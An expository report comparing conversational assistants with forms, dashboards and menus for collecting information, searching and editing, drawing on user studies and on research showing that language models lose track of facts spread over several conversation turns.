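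However, the model followed up on 96% to 99% of first answers, depending on the question, even though nearly all of the answers about issues and the economy were already relevant. An assistant that did this would soon become tiresome, and the survey's participants did report a slightly worse experience. The model was a descendant of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so a current model should be better at recognising when an answer is complete.

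### Asking users to confirm

The second group in the same experiment is relevant to a common design in which the user describes something in their own words, and the assistant uses the description to fill in a field and asks the user to confirm it. The table gives two measures of the model's precision, the share of its categories that were correct. One is based on participants' confirmations, and the other on human coders' checks of a sample of 100 answers for each question.

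| What the model had to categorise | Right according to the participant | Right according to human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% |
| View of the economy, good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to acquiescence, people's tendency to say yes to whatever someone proposes. Participants chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders thought it applied to 10% to 40% of answers. Participants also know better than coders what they meant, which may account for part of the gap.

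Asking the patient "You'd like Thursday at 10:20, is that right?" is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. In the eight-field example, a patient checking a prefilled form was assumed to catch two mistakes in three, and these figures suggest that a yes-or-no question in the chat could catch fewer. Showing the chosen value next to the alternatives may work better, because the user has to compare options rather than just agree. Barari and colleagues did not test this design. People may also check a medical appointment more closely than a label for their opinion of the economy.

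The results also show that free text gains little for plain facts that people can pick from a list, such as their preferred news source. The model did worst at identifying this. Participants said it was right only 66% of the time, counting the cases in which it found no category. A stronger model would make fewer such mistakes, but a menu avoids them whenever the right answer is on it.

### Health information

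Health care forms are often long and full of medical terms. In *Virtual Conversational Agents versus Online Forms*, Soni, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) had people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, complete the same standard health assessment with a chatbot and on an online form, in varying order. Participants rated the chatbot more favourably although it took longer. The extra time is reasonable for a patient who can spare it, but the participants were paid online workers rather than patients waiting for treatment, and they could compare the two formats directly, which real patients can seldom do.

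Another option is to keep the form and use the chat only to explain it. In a pilot with 300 Australian adults, one group filled in an online questionnaire alone, while the other could ask a chatbot what an item meant. The researchers made some items confusing on purpose to test whether the help improved the answers, and the results broadly favoured the chatbot. This arrangement suits a patient who understands nine questions out of ten, because they need to chat only about the tenth.

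The most serious failure is when nobody asks the patient for the information. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what condition the person might have and what kind of care to seek. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever source they liked, such as a search engine. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the fourth group.

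Part of the loss came from people leaving out details. They had the whole scenario in front of them, but in more than half of a sample of 30 conversations, their first message included only some of the relevant details. A doctor would have asked for the rest, but the models often answered without them, and a missing symptom can be the one that distinguishes a migraine from a brain bleed. Some of the loss came later, when a model named a relevant condition and the user did not include it in the final answer.

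Structured history-taking, in which the assistant works through a set list of questions about symptoms before giving advice, seems the natural remedy. The trial did not test it, but the experiments on reviews and on follow-up questions support it indirectly, since both show that people give more information when prompted. A fuller history could address only the first kind of loss, so a user who receives four possible diagnoses and picks the wrong one would still need the advice presented more clearly. All three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask for missing details more often without a checklist.

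### Matching the method to the information

The evidence favours structured controls for questions with a fixed set of valid answers, such as a date of birth or a choice of available appointments. People answer these questions faster on a form, and nothing suggests that they answer more accurately in conversation. The exception is a form on another website, because the number of people who drop out when sent there may outweigh the time saved.

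Opinions need more care, because the format can change both the opinions people report and the effort they put into them. Researchers at WHU, a German business school, and the Rotterdam School of Management found that customers gave more positive reviews to a chatbot, and that even basic humanlike features could make them feel joy. Together with the tendency to say yes, this suggests that companies that want honest criticism should keep their chatbots plain and ask neutral questions. Rating scales work well as buttons, in a chat or on a page. If the reasons behind a rating matter, one follow-up question is worth the small extra effort.

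A fixed form is the wrong way to start collecting a narrative, such as how a knee injury happened, because its designer can't foresee the story. Chat alone isn't much better, because people write so little in it. The most promising design lets users tell the story freely, asks about whatever is missing, and then shows them the resulting facts to correct. Some evidence supports each step, but none of these experiments tested the whole sequence against a good form.

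Evidence is mixed on whether people disclose more sensitive information in a chat or on a form. In Beam's experiment, teachers reported more symptoms of depression and anxiety to the chatbot than on the web form, by about 0.2 standard deviations. They reported slightly less distress about work, family and money to the chatbot, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which people disclosed more when they believed they were talking to a computer than when they believed a human was listening. They also cite a web survey in which people admitted to less drug use when the page looked more human. The sense that nobody is judging may therefore matter more than the choice between chat and form, and a warm, humanlike personality could weaken that sense.

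Privacy also depends on where the answers go. Zarouali and colleagues note that a chatbot inside a commercial messaging app may expose answers about health or politics to the company that runs the app, so a private form can be safer even if people would say more in the chat. Passwords and payment details always need secure entry.

Speech complicates disclosure further, and the experiments above mostly used text. Speaking saves the user from typing, but other people in the room can hear the answers. Playing the questions through headphones protects privacy better, and Beam cites a study in rural Liberia and Malawi that used recorded questions to ask about violence by a partner. People reported more violence this way, but a third of them failed simple screening questions because the technology was unfamiliar. More disclosure is of little use if people misunderstood the questions, so a spoken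 interview about a sensitive subject should begin by checking that the user can follow it.

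## Searching, comparing and editing by chat or by direct controls

Booking an appointment mostly requires a patient to give information, while searching for a clinic, comparing it with another or editing a letter to an employer also requires taking in information and acting on it. Results conflict more across experiments on these tasks than across the survey experiments. Chat is sometimes faster, and the result depends heavily on what the chat returns, how much practice people have had and how good the alternative interface is.

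### Chatbots and dashboards for factory data

In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, 20 people, mostly computer science students standing in for managers, answered questions about a simulated factory using a commercial dashboard and a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Two tasks asked for a particular fact. The other two required weighing several figures, for example to find the cutting machine that would save the most energy if it switched itself off when idle. Each person did one task of each kind with each interface, so only ten people used each interface for any given task.

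The chatbot significantly reduced the time people took, by 41% on the first lookup and 46% on the first problem. People took 8% longer with it on the second lookup and 30% longer on the second problem, but with so few participants those differences could easily be chance. Accuracy was the same on the first lookup. On the second, chatbot users were right 40 percentage points more often, though this could also be chance. They did significantly better on the first problem, with no clear difference on the second. People reported less mental effort with the chatbot on all four tasks, but the difference was significant only on the first lookup. In total, four of the twelve comparisons were significant, and none of the four would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

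Preferences also varied by task. For lookups, eight people preferred the chatbot, four preferred the dashboard and eight chose both. For problems, 11 preferred the chatbot, three preferred the dashboard and six chose both. When speed mattered, 15 would use the chatbot and three the dashboard. But when they needed to be confident in the answer, 18 chose the dashboard and nobody chose the chatbot alone.

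The interviews help explain this split. With the chatbot, people did not have to find the right view or remember numbers while they looked for others. With the dashboard, they could see the figures behind a conclusion. Some people asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether the answer would change, which used up part of the time it had saved. The dashboard had failures too, such as when one person zoomed in on a machine and could not find the way back.

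*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* comes from largely the same research group, but its data are new. The first study ran from March to June 2025. For the second, the researchers recruited 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries between December 2025 and February 2026. They gave each manager either a GPT-4o chatbot or a newly built dashboard. Everyone did the same three tasks in order of difficulty, starting with finding the day with the lowest consumption. The table shows the estimated averages.

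| Task | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 81 seconds | 118 seconds | 93% | 86% |
| Middle | 209 seconds | 181 seconds | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 380 seconds | 339 seconds | 47% | 50% |

The chatbot was clearly faster on the easiest task. It was slower on the other two, but those differences could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the chatbot lost its advantage in time and accuracy between the easiest task and the hardest. Its advantage in mental effort also shrank, from 1.74 to 0.78 on the statistical scale the researchers used. They write that this advantage disappeared, but their own estimates still show one on the hardest task, so managers found the chatbot less demanding even when it no longer saved them time.

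One explanation is that users can find the lowest value in a list with one question, but they need several questions to make a decision that depends on several figures, and answers that arrive one after another are hard to compare.

The study may make chat look better than it would be for a patient at home, who has no well-worded question to paste. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted in at least part of the task's wording, and on average they finished about a minute sooner than the rest. Dropout and exclusions may also have biased the results, since 100 of the 234 managers who entered the main study do not appear in the analysis.

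### Refining a chart in words or with controls

Chat did worse in *A Comparative Evaluation of Natural Language and Dashboard Visualization Interfaces* (Besharati Amirkandeh and Reilly, 2025). In the study, 24 students answered questions about live data from a fish farm, such as whether salinity fell as dissolved oxygen rose. Each student did ten tasks on a commercial dashboard and ten with a chatbot that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn requests into charts, with a limit of three minutes per task.

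Students finished 88% of the tasks in time with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot. On two of the ten tasks, everyone finished with the dashboard but only 59% did with the chatbot. The dashboard was also faster overall, and the time comparison probably understates the gap because it covers only finished tasks. Accuracy and overall usability ratings hardly differed. The abstract reports higher mental demand with the chatbot, but only the difference in time pressure remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

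The poor result may be due to what the fish-farm chatbot returned. It drew a chart, and the student still had to read the answer off it, whereas the factory chatbot looked up the figures, did any calculation and gave an answer. Several students had trouble getting exact values from the charts, while one described finding the highest salinity on the dashboard just by hovering over the line. The students had also watched a tutorial, taken a guided tour and done two practice tasks on each interface, so they had done much of the work of learning the dashboard before the timing began. A weaker model is an unlikely explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer than the GPT-4o used in the factory studies.

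In the fish-farm study, once the first chart appeared, students using the dashboard could change it by ticking a box or adjusting the dates. In the chat, each change took another written request, and an ambiguous one could produce the wrong chart. Students complained that they had to ask many questions to reach their goal and that typing was slower than clicking for routine changes. The chatbot was also poor at zooming and at adjusting time intervals and axes.

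However, clicking became tedious when students wanted to change many things at once. Hiding most of the lines on a crowded chart took a separate click for each, because the dashboard had no button to clear them all. One sentence, such as "show only oxygen and salinity", could do the same. Hutchins and colleagues had pointed out this weakness with whole classes of items in 1985.

Seven of the students recommended creating or adjusting a chart with the chatbot and refining it with the dashboard's controls. A patient looking for a clinic could likewise ask a chatbot for those near work that are open after six, then click a column to sort them by waiting time. Besharati Amirkandeh and Reilly did not test combining chat with direct controls.

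### Practice, menus and guided tools

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, which favours whichever interface is easier to start using. In *Conversational versus graphical user interfaces*, Liu, Rietz and Maedche (2025) had people make decisions repeatedly with each kind of interface. The conversational interface took less effort to learn, but the graphical one had advantages in repeated use. The graphical interface particularly suited people who scored high on rational decision style, roughly a habit of gathering and comparing information before choosing.

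Practice could also explain the managers' results. They all did the hardest task last, when the dashboard users were already familiar with the interface. The chatbot's advantage may have shrunk because the tasks got harder, because the dashboard got easier to use, or both.

In older studies, chat did worse than menus and search pages. Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres (2022) found that a chatbot demanded more mental effort than a menu and left people less satisfied (*User interactions with chatbot interfaces vs. Menu-based interfaces*). Fergencs compared a chatbot with the search page of a medical resource centre's website and found the chatbot less usable and no more engaging (*Engagement and Usability of Conversational Search*). Neither result is a good guide to how well people would do with a current assistant, but both are reasons not to replace a working menu just because chat seems more modern.

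*From Clicks to Conversations* (Wen, Kochhar and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest advantage for conversation. In the study, 51 people, about a quarter of them new to statistics, tried ten tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or removing outliers, in each of five programs. Four were the established packages SPSS, SAS, Stata and JMP, and the fifth was StatZ, a conversational agent the researchers had built. People got 80% of the tasks right with StatZ, 46% with Stata and about 30% with each of the others.

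StatZ also took less time, about 16 minutes compared with 19.5 to 21 for the older packages. But people were supposed to stop after 20 minutes, so many had probably run out of time on the older packages, and the averages don't show how long the work would have taken without the limit.

It is doubtful how much of this success is due to conversation. StatZ explains each step, and the user picks a method from a short list, such as four ways to rescale a column of numbers, which is an in-chat control. Wen and colleagues credit the guidance and the limited choice. StatZ covers 42 methods, and the researchers built it around the same common operations that they then tested. The established packages do far more, which is partly why their menus are so crowded. Also, 92% of participants asked an AI assistant for help with the older packages, so they had guidance there too, in a separate window. The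 experiment is good evidence that beginners do better with a small guided tool than with a large general one, but it didn't test whether StatZ would have done worse as ordinary menus with the same explanations.

### Editing by pointing

To edit something, the user has to indicate what to change and how. In the request "make the second sentence of the third paragraph less formal", most of the words only locate the sentence. A user who can select the sentence only has to write "less formal".

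DirectGPT, a prototype that Masson and colleagues presented in 2024, keeps the text, code or picture on the screen, and the user selects a part and applies an instruction to it. In a test, 12 people edited faster and wrote shorter prompts with DirectGPT than with ordinary ChatGPT. DirectGPT is a layer on top of ChatGPT, so the improvement probably came from the interface rather than from a better model. Twelve people are too few for a reliable estimate of how much time selecting saves, but it probably does save time, because selecting a sentence takes about a second, which is usually faster than describing it, however well the model understands the description.

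For changes throughout a document, such as cutting the whole letter by a third, describing the change in words is still quicker, so a good editor accepts instructions whether or not the user has selected text.

### Trust that does not follow accuracy

So far, people's opinions of an interface have poorly predicted how well they did with it. The fish-farm students rated two interfaces about equally, even though they finished far more tasks with one. Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *To Trust or Not To Trust*, studied this problem directly by varying both the interface and the accuracy of the system behind it.

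The study recruited 240 people online to look for student housing in the Dutch city of Delft. Half used a chat agent built with Dialogflow, an older Google toolkit for chatbots, and half used a web page with filters. Half of each group got an accurate system, which recommended the one house that met all the requirements if the user had entered them correctly. The other half got a system that recommended a wrong house at random. People could accept the recommendation or look through all the houses themselves. Each person did one search with three requirements and one with five, and rated the system after each. The table covers the 228 people with valid submissions.

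| Condition | Trust (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Searches ending with the right house | Searches in which people viewed all houses | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, accurate | 3.87 | 3.95 | 65% | 38% | 3.5 minutes |
| Chat, inaccurate | 3.45 | 3.51 | 42% | 65% | 3.9 minutes |
| Web page, accurate | 2.35 | 2.21 | 63% | 72% | 4.6 minutes |
| Web page, inaccurate | 2.37 | 2.25 | 53% | 86% | 5.3 minutes |

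People trusted the inaccurate chat more than the accurate web page, by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, although they found the right house much less often with the chat. A company choosing between the two by trust or satisfaction scores would have picked the chat.

Chat users trusted the system 0.43 points less when it was inaccurate, but the choice of interface affected trust two and a half to three and a half times as much. On the web page, accuracy had no effect on trust. Chat users' behaviour reflected accuracy better than their trust ratings did. They looked through the full list in 38% of searches when the system was accurate and in 65% when it was not. Many of them presumably noticed that something was wrong, checked, and still gave the system a fairly good rating.

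Gupta and colleagues suggest that chat users finished sooner because they trusted the system and checked less. With the inaccurate system, chat users found the right house in 42% of searches and web users in 53%, which fits this explanation, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

The trust score also measures more than trust, since it averages 26 questions about recommender systems, including how useful and easy to use they are. The satisfaction score reuses six of the trust score's eight groups of questions, so the two scores aren't independent evidence. The web page may also have been a weak comparison. It scored below the middle of the scale even when its recommendations were right, and in about three quarters of searches people submitted a house they had picked themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people trust chat more than a good web page, but it does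 show that people can rate one interface higher and get better results with the other.

Satisfaction alone is weak evidence that an assistant chose the right interface, because people can only rate what they have noticed. A patient who asked for step-free access and got an appointment at a clinic with stairs may rate the conversation highly until the day of the visit. Preference studies of generated interfaces have the same weakness. Ratings are some evidence of whether people enjoyed an interface and might return to it, but someone has to check the house, the booking or the edited letter against the request to find out whether the interface served the user's goal.

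### Limits on the user's side and on the model's side

The models in these experiments are now old. Stronger models should remove many of the problems caused by model errors, such as misreading a request or giving a wrong figure. They will not change how fast people type or how many figures people can keep in mind, which also explain some of the results.

Many of the complaints about chat concern the model or the software around it. The factory users asked questions twice because they doubted the answers, and the fish-farm students had to rephrase requests and got charts that were hard to read. The chatbot that Nguyen and colleagues tested took more mental effort to use than a menu, while the GPT-4o chatbots took less than a dashboard. The factory researchers suggest that better language models explain the reversal, though the tasks and the interfaces the chatbots were compared with also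 differed.

Pointing should keep its advantage over describing, and an overview should remain useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to ask. One of the 20 factory participants found the dashboard useful for discovering a question and the chatbot useful once there was one. People who use a screen regularly should also keep the benefit of practice, since they can click without composing anything. An assistant that remembers the user's habits could narrow that gap by accepting much shorter requests.

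It is harder to say whether chat will keep losing its advantage on complex tasks. According to *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Speier and Morris found a similar pattern in 2003, when text queries were more accurate for simple decisions and a visual interface was better for complex ones. Because that finding came long before LLM chatbots, it suggests that the limit lies with users. But GPT-4o may also have struggled with the harder questions, as its users scored only 47% on the hardest task. A current model might solve that task in one reply, so users would not have to compare information across turns. Repeating the experiment with a current model and the same dashboard would help settle this. If the chatbot's advantage still shrank, limits in users' memory and reading would be the likelier cause.

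Even lasting human limits, such as memory, matter less when the model does the comparing. Users don't have to remember the figures for 20 machines if the rule for choosing is clear and the model applies it correctly. But a patient choosing a clinic may not realise that a shorter wait is worth a longer journey until they see the list.

Checking a chatbot's answers is also likely to remain a problem. The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's, but chatbot users were more willing to act if they could verify the information with another analytical tool. A more accurate model needs checking less often, but users still can't distinguish a confidently worded wrong answer from a right one just by reading it. An assistant can help by showing the figures it used next to its conclusion.

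The housing experiment varied the quality of the recommendations while keeping each interface the same, so it gives a rough idea of what greater accuracy might do. More accurate recommendations raised the share of correct choices by 23 percentage points in the chat and by 10 on the web page. The difference between those gains could be chance, but it makes sense if chat users are more inclined to accept the system's recommendations. Better models may therefore strengthen the case for chat when people want a recommendation. They can also improve structured interfaces, for example by explaining a dashboard or guiding a beginner through SPSS, so a fair comparison would use the same model in both.

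## Noticing that a conversation is failing

An assistant that chooses conversation over a structured interface at the start has only the user's opening message to go on, and later messages may show that it chose wrongly. The signs are easy to observe, but each also appears in conversations that are going well.

### Signs in the user's messages

People whose request fails often reword it and try again. A patient who asks for "something after work" and then for "a time when I've finished my job" probably got an answer that missed the point. But people also reword a request because they learned something from the answer. If the second version is "after work, and near the station", the patient is refining the request, and moving them to a form would interrupt useful work. The assistant can usually tell which is happening by checking whether the new message adds information.

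Repeated corrections of the same field are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the assistant isn't keeping track of the value. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, includes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an old price after the user had revised it several times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more consistent. Repeated changes can also mean that the user's plans keep changing, which doesn't show a problem with the assistant. For example, a patient might move a visit to Thursday and then to Friday because a colleague has swapped shifts.

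The number of fields a conversation has settled is a better sign of whether it is failing than a growing number of turns, which means little by itself. Four turns that settle nothing suggest a problem. A conversation that takes eight turns to fill eight fields is slow but productive, and a patient deciding between surgery and physiotherapy may need twenty turns and find them all useful.

A user who gives contradictory facts, such as two dates of birth, may have lost track of what they have already entered, which a visible record would fix. They may also be booking for two people, in which case asking who the appointment is for will help more than a form with room for only one patient.

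The most direct sign is a request to see everything at once. But if the user only wants a last look before confirming, or a list to forward to someone else, a few lines of text are enough. If the user then starts editing that text by description ("change the fourth one"), an editable list is better.

Many failing conversations show none of these signs, because users can't correct a mistake they haven't noticed. So the assistant also has to watch for its own errors.

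### How the model loses track

A language model has no separate record of a booking unless a developer gives it one. It writes each reply from the transcript so far, which includes its own earlier replies. If it guessed early that the patient wanted a morning visit, the guess stays in the transcript beside what the patient wrote.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much harm this does. They took about 600 complete instructions from existing tests of six tasks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other pieces supply the setting, the rate, the target and the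 melting.

A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The model under test ended up with the same facts as in the original instruction, so any drop in score had to come from how it received them. As a check, the researchers put all the pieces into one bulleted message. Models scored 95% as well on this as on the original, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

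Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, spreading the facts over several turns reduced scores by an average of 39%. To find out whether the models had lost ability or reliability, the researchers ran each instruction ten times and compared the scores *S*:

aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*

Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. The models could usually still solve the problem, but were much less likely to do so in any particular conversation. An assistant that handles one patient's changes perfectly may therefore muddle the next patient's. Removing most of the randomness from how a model chooses its words did not fix the unreliability.

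Laban and colleagues trace the problem to models that answer too early and fill in missing details with assumptions. The models then build on those answers even when new facts contradict them. They also give too much weight to the first and last turns and write long replies that introduce more assumptions. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues defend the early guess as a reasonable attempt to help a typical user. They argue that the trouble starts when the user carries on without objecting and the model treats that as approval.

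The loss depends on the task. Laban and colleagues found none in translation, where the model could handle each new batch of sentences separately. Each answer in a booking also fills its own field, but the closest match among their tasks is writing a command to another program with the right value in every slot. Models do badly at that when the values arrive over several turns.

### Results on newer models

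The effect persists in newer models. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, though some models lost only 10% to 20% in Python programming.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four of the original tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7% when everything was in one message and 55.4% when the facts were spread over several. The table shows two of the newer models.

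| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several messages | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Mathematics | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Commands to other software | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, whereas *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* credited a model with its best attempt at any point in the conversation, according to its 2026 version. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on database queries, which may reflect a limit in the test as well as in the models.

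In the same experiment, accuracy fell by another 8 points when the simulated user proposed a change and then withdrew it, although the task stayed the same. In 60% of the new errors, the final reply contained the withdrawn value. A patient who writes "Could we do Friday? No, leave it at Thursday" may therefore end up with a Friday appointment, so the assistant should check its record after any proposed change, even one the user withdraws.

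Other studies found smaller declines. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users revealed facts, revised them and switched tasks, making six such changes in each conversation. GPT-5.5's score fell from 99% to 80.5% in mathematics but only from 86% to 80% in software engineering. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. However, the follow-ups were different requests, so that gap doesn't isolate the effect of conversation.

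As of late 2026, the effect is small for some models in programming but remains large when a model has to put many separate facts into a query or a command. The strongest systems now available are newer than any model tested and may do better. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and more training alone cannot close the gap. The progress in programming makes that hard to believe of every task, although a model still can't know a fact that the user hasn't given.

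### Restating the facts in one message

If scattered facts and old guesses cause the trouble, putting the facts together should help. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on four tasks.

| How the facts reach the model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One new fact per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Each message also repeats all earlier facts | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One fact per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |
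| All the facts in one list, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| The original instruction, in a new conversation | 86.8 | 93.0 |

A final restatement recovered about half of the loss, and a new conversation recovered nearly all of it. The restatement probably recovered less because the model's old answers were still in the transcript. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation is failing to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new chat.

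Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this explanation on five models. They kept the user's messages, replaced all but the last of the model's replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. Commands to other software improved with all five models, while programming got worse with four, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. An assistant taking a booking should therefore keep the details the user gave and drop its own guesses, but an assistant editing a program or a letter also needs the current draft.

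An ordinary summary may not be enough. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, summarising the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average score only from 53.6% to 54.7%. Having a model rewrite the conversation as one complete request raised it to 73.9%. The rewriting model followed rules, such as taking facts only from the user and ignoring the assistant's replies, that were drawn from earlier failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

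The assistant can also avoid the early guesses by collecting all the facts before it answers. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small models to wait or ask when something was missing. In mathematics, the models then reached 92% to 100% of their performance when given everything in a single message. The first stage of training made them hold back too often, and a second stage had to correct this. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) provides a test of when to stop asking, using 1,661 points in 423 conversations. At some of these points the model has enough facts to answer, and at others it still needs more.

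A form first collects the facts in one record. To get the full benefit, the application should send that record straight to the booking software or to a model that hasn't seen the chat. If it adds the completed form to the end of a long transcript, the transcript still contains the old guesses, as it did with the final restatement.

The assistant can also rebuild the record in the background, so a confused model is not enough reason to redirect the user. The case for redirecting is much stronger if the user also needs to see the record, correct it or compare the values in it.

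### Open and restricted prompts on the telephone

Designers of telephone systems had to detect failing conversations long before language models, because speech recognition was poor. *Predicting and Adapting to Poor Speech Recognition in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Pan, 2000) describes TOOT, which gave train times over the phone. TOOT began with "How may I help you?" and didn't repeat back what it had heard. If recognition worked, a caller could give both cities, the day and the time in one sentence. But when one caller asked for a train to New York City, TOOT registered a request for Washington DC on a Thursday.

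To learn what a failing call looks like, Litman and Pan took 120 earlier calls and classed a call as bad if TOOT had misrecognised more than 11% of the caller's turns, which gave them 75 bad calls and 45 good ones. They gave a learning program 23 measurements of each call. The best rule it found used only one measurement, and predicted a bad call if the speech recogniser's confidence fell below a set level in more than 3% of turns. The rule was right for almost 80% of the calls, compared with 62% for calling all of them bad.

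TOOT first applied the rule after four turns, so one doubtful turn (25%) was enough to trigger a change. It then took more control of the conversation and began its prompts by repeating what it had recognized. If the next four turns also included a doubtful one, it switched to asking for one item at a time and confirming each answer. It never returned to open prompts.

Six students used the adaptive version for four tasks each, and six others used a version that kept its open prompts throughout. Average task success was 65% with the adaptive version and 23% with the fixed one, counting half a success when a student found only one of the two facts a task required. The adaptive calls were also shorter, though that difference could be due to chance.

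The experiment doesn't show that starting open and then switching is better than starting restricted. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a fixed version that asked for one item at a time did as well as an open version whose prompts callers could change themselves, though Litman and Pan suspected that experienced callers would have done worse with the fixed version. A crude detector was good enough for TOOT because an unnecessary switch added only a few questions to the call. The same group's project page, *Predicting and Adapting to Problematic Dialogues*, describes learned rules for passing a caller to a human operator, where a mistaken switch has worse consequences.

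Restricted prompts suit people who know the answer but can't get the system to understand it. A TOOT caller knew which city to ask for, but someone with a billing problem may not know which department handles it. *Design Techniques to Increase Robustness*, a paper on call-centre systems, reports that as touch-tone menus become more complex, callers get frustrated, make more routing errors and use the system less.

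In 2002, Suhm and colleagues compared a touch-tone menu with a system that let callers describe their problem in their own words. Human Factors International, a usability consultancy, reports that the open system routed calls faster and more accurately, and that callers clearly preferred it. Avoiding a wrong transfer saved about 164 seconds, because callers had to explain their problem again to each new agent. Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing* cites a comparison in which an open prompt beat menus with only eight destinations.

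In *Choosing speech or touchtone modality for navigation* (Lai and Lee, 2002), 16 people retrieved telephone messages by speech and by touch-tone. Touch-tone was faster and more successful, yet most people preferred to speak. A mailbox needs only a few commands, which may explain why buttons did better there than in a call centre. A modern assistant should find out why a conversation is failing before it shows a menu. A date picker, for example, helps only if a patient already knows what to book.

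### A failing conversation, message by message

In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, a patient wants a series of physiotherapy sessions. The assistant starts with a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) that an editable list would serve the patient better than conversation. After each message, it multiplies the odds by how many times as common such a message is in conversations that need the list as in those that don't.

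| The patient's message | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks for six weekly sessions after work, none in the school holidays | – | 10% |
| 2. Moves the session on Tuesday 26 January to that Thursday | 1.5 | 14% |
| 3. Asks about parking | 1 | 14% |
| 4. Asks for a later time on the Thursday | 1.5 | 20% |
| 5. Repeats that the session is on Thursday | 4 | 50% |
| 6. Asks to see all six dates | 2 | 67% |

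The first message states a rule for the whole series, so conversation is a good place to start. The assistant proposes six Tuesdays at 17:30, skipping the holiday week. The patient then moves one session because of a parents' evening. This is a single change with a new reason, so it is only weak evidence that the conversation is failing. The parking question lengthens the conversation but has nothing to do with the dates.

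In the fourth message, the patient asks for 18:30 on the Thursday because work finishes later that day. This is the second change to the same session, but it too adds new information. The assistant then mistakenly confirms 18:30 on Tuesday 26 January, the date the patient had replaced.

By the fifth message, the evidence is strong enough to offer a form. The patient repeats an earlier correction and adds nothing new, which raises the probability to 50%, above the 42% threshold from the earlier booking example. The assistant should correct the date and then show the six sessions in the chat as an editable list. It should fill in the list from the patient's messages and the clinic's calendar, not from its own last reply, which contains the wrong date.

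If the assistant doesn't offer the list, the patient's request to see all six dates strengthens the case further. But if the assistant had got the Thursday right, there would have been no fifth message, and the same request would have raised the probability only from 20% to 33%. In that case, listing the dates in six lines of text would have been enough.

A developer could estimate the ratios from logged conversations, much as Litman and Pan learned their rule from old calls, or train the whole policy with reinforcement learning. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent, but they often aren't. One wrong date can lead to a correction, a contradiction and a request for the full list, so an assistant that treats all three as independent evidence will redirect the user too early.

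## Choosing between buttons, generated interfaces and outside tools

An assistant that has decided to redirect still has to choose a destination. The destinations differ mainly in how much they interrupt the user.

| Destination | What the user has to do | What it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-chat control | Tap or drag once, with the text box still open | A choice between a few known options, or a setting that is hard to describe | The right option is missing, or the control has little effect |
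| Prefilled form | Check several values together | A booking whose details the user has mostly given | The user overlooks a wrong value |
| Generated interface | Wait, then work out an unfamiliar page | Comparing or exploring when no ready-made tool exists | The page breaks, or a button does nothing |
| Handoff | Open another site, and often log in and retype | Payments, passwords, and work that an established application does better | The details get lost, or the link is dead |

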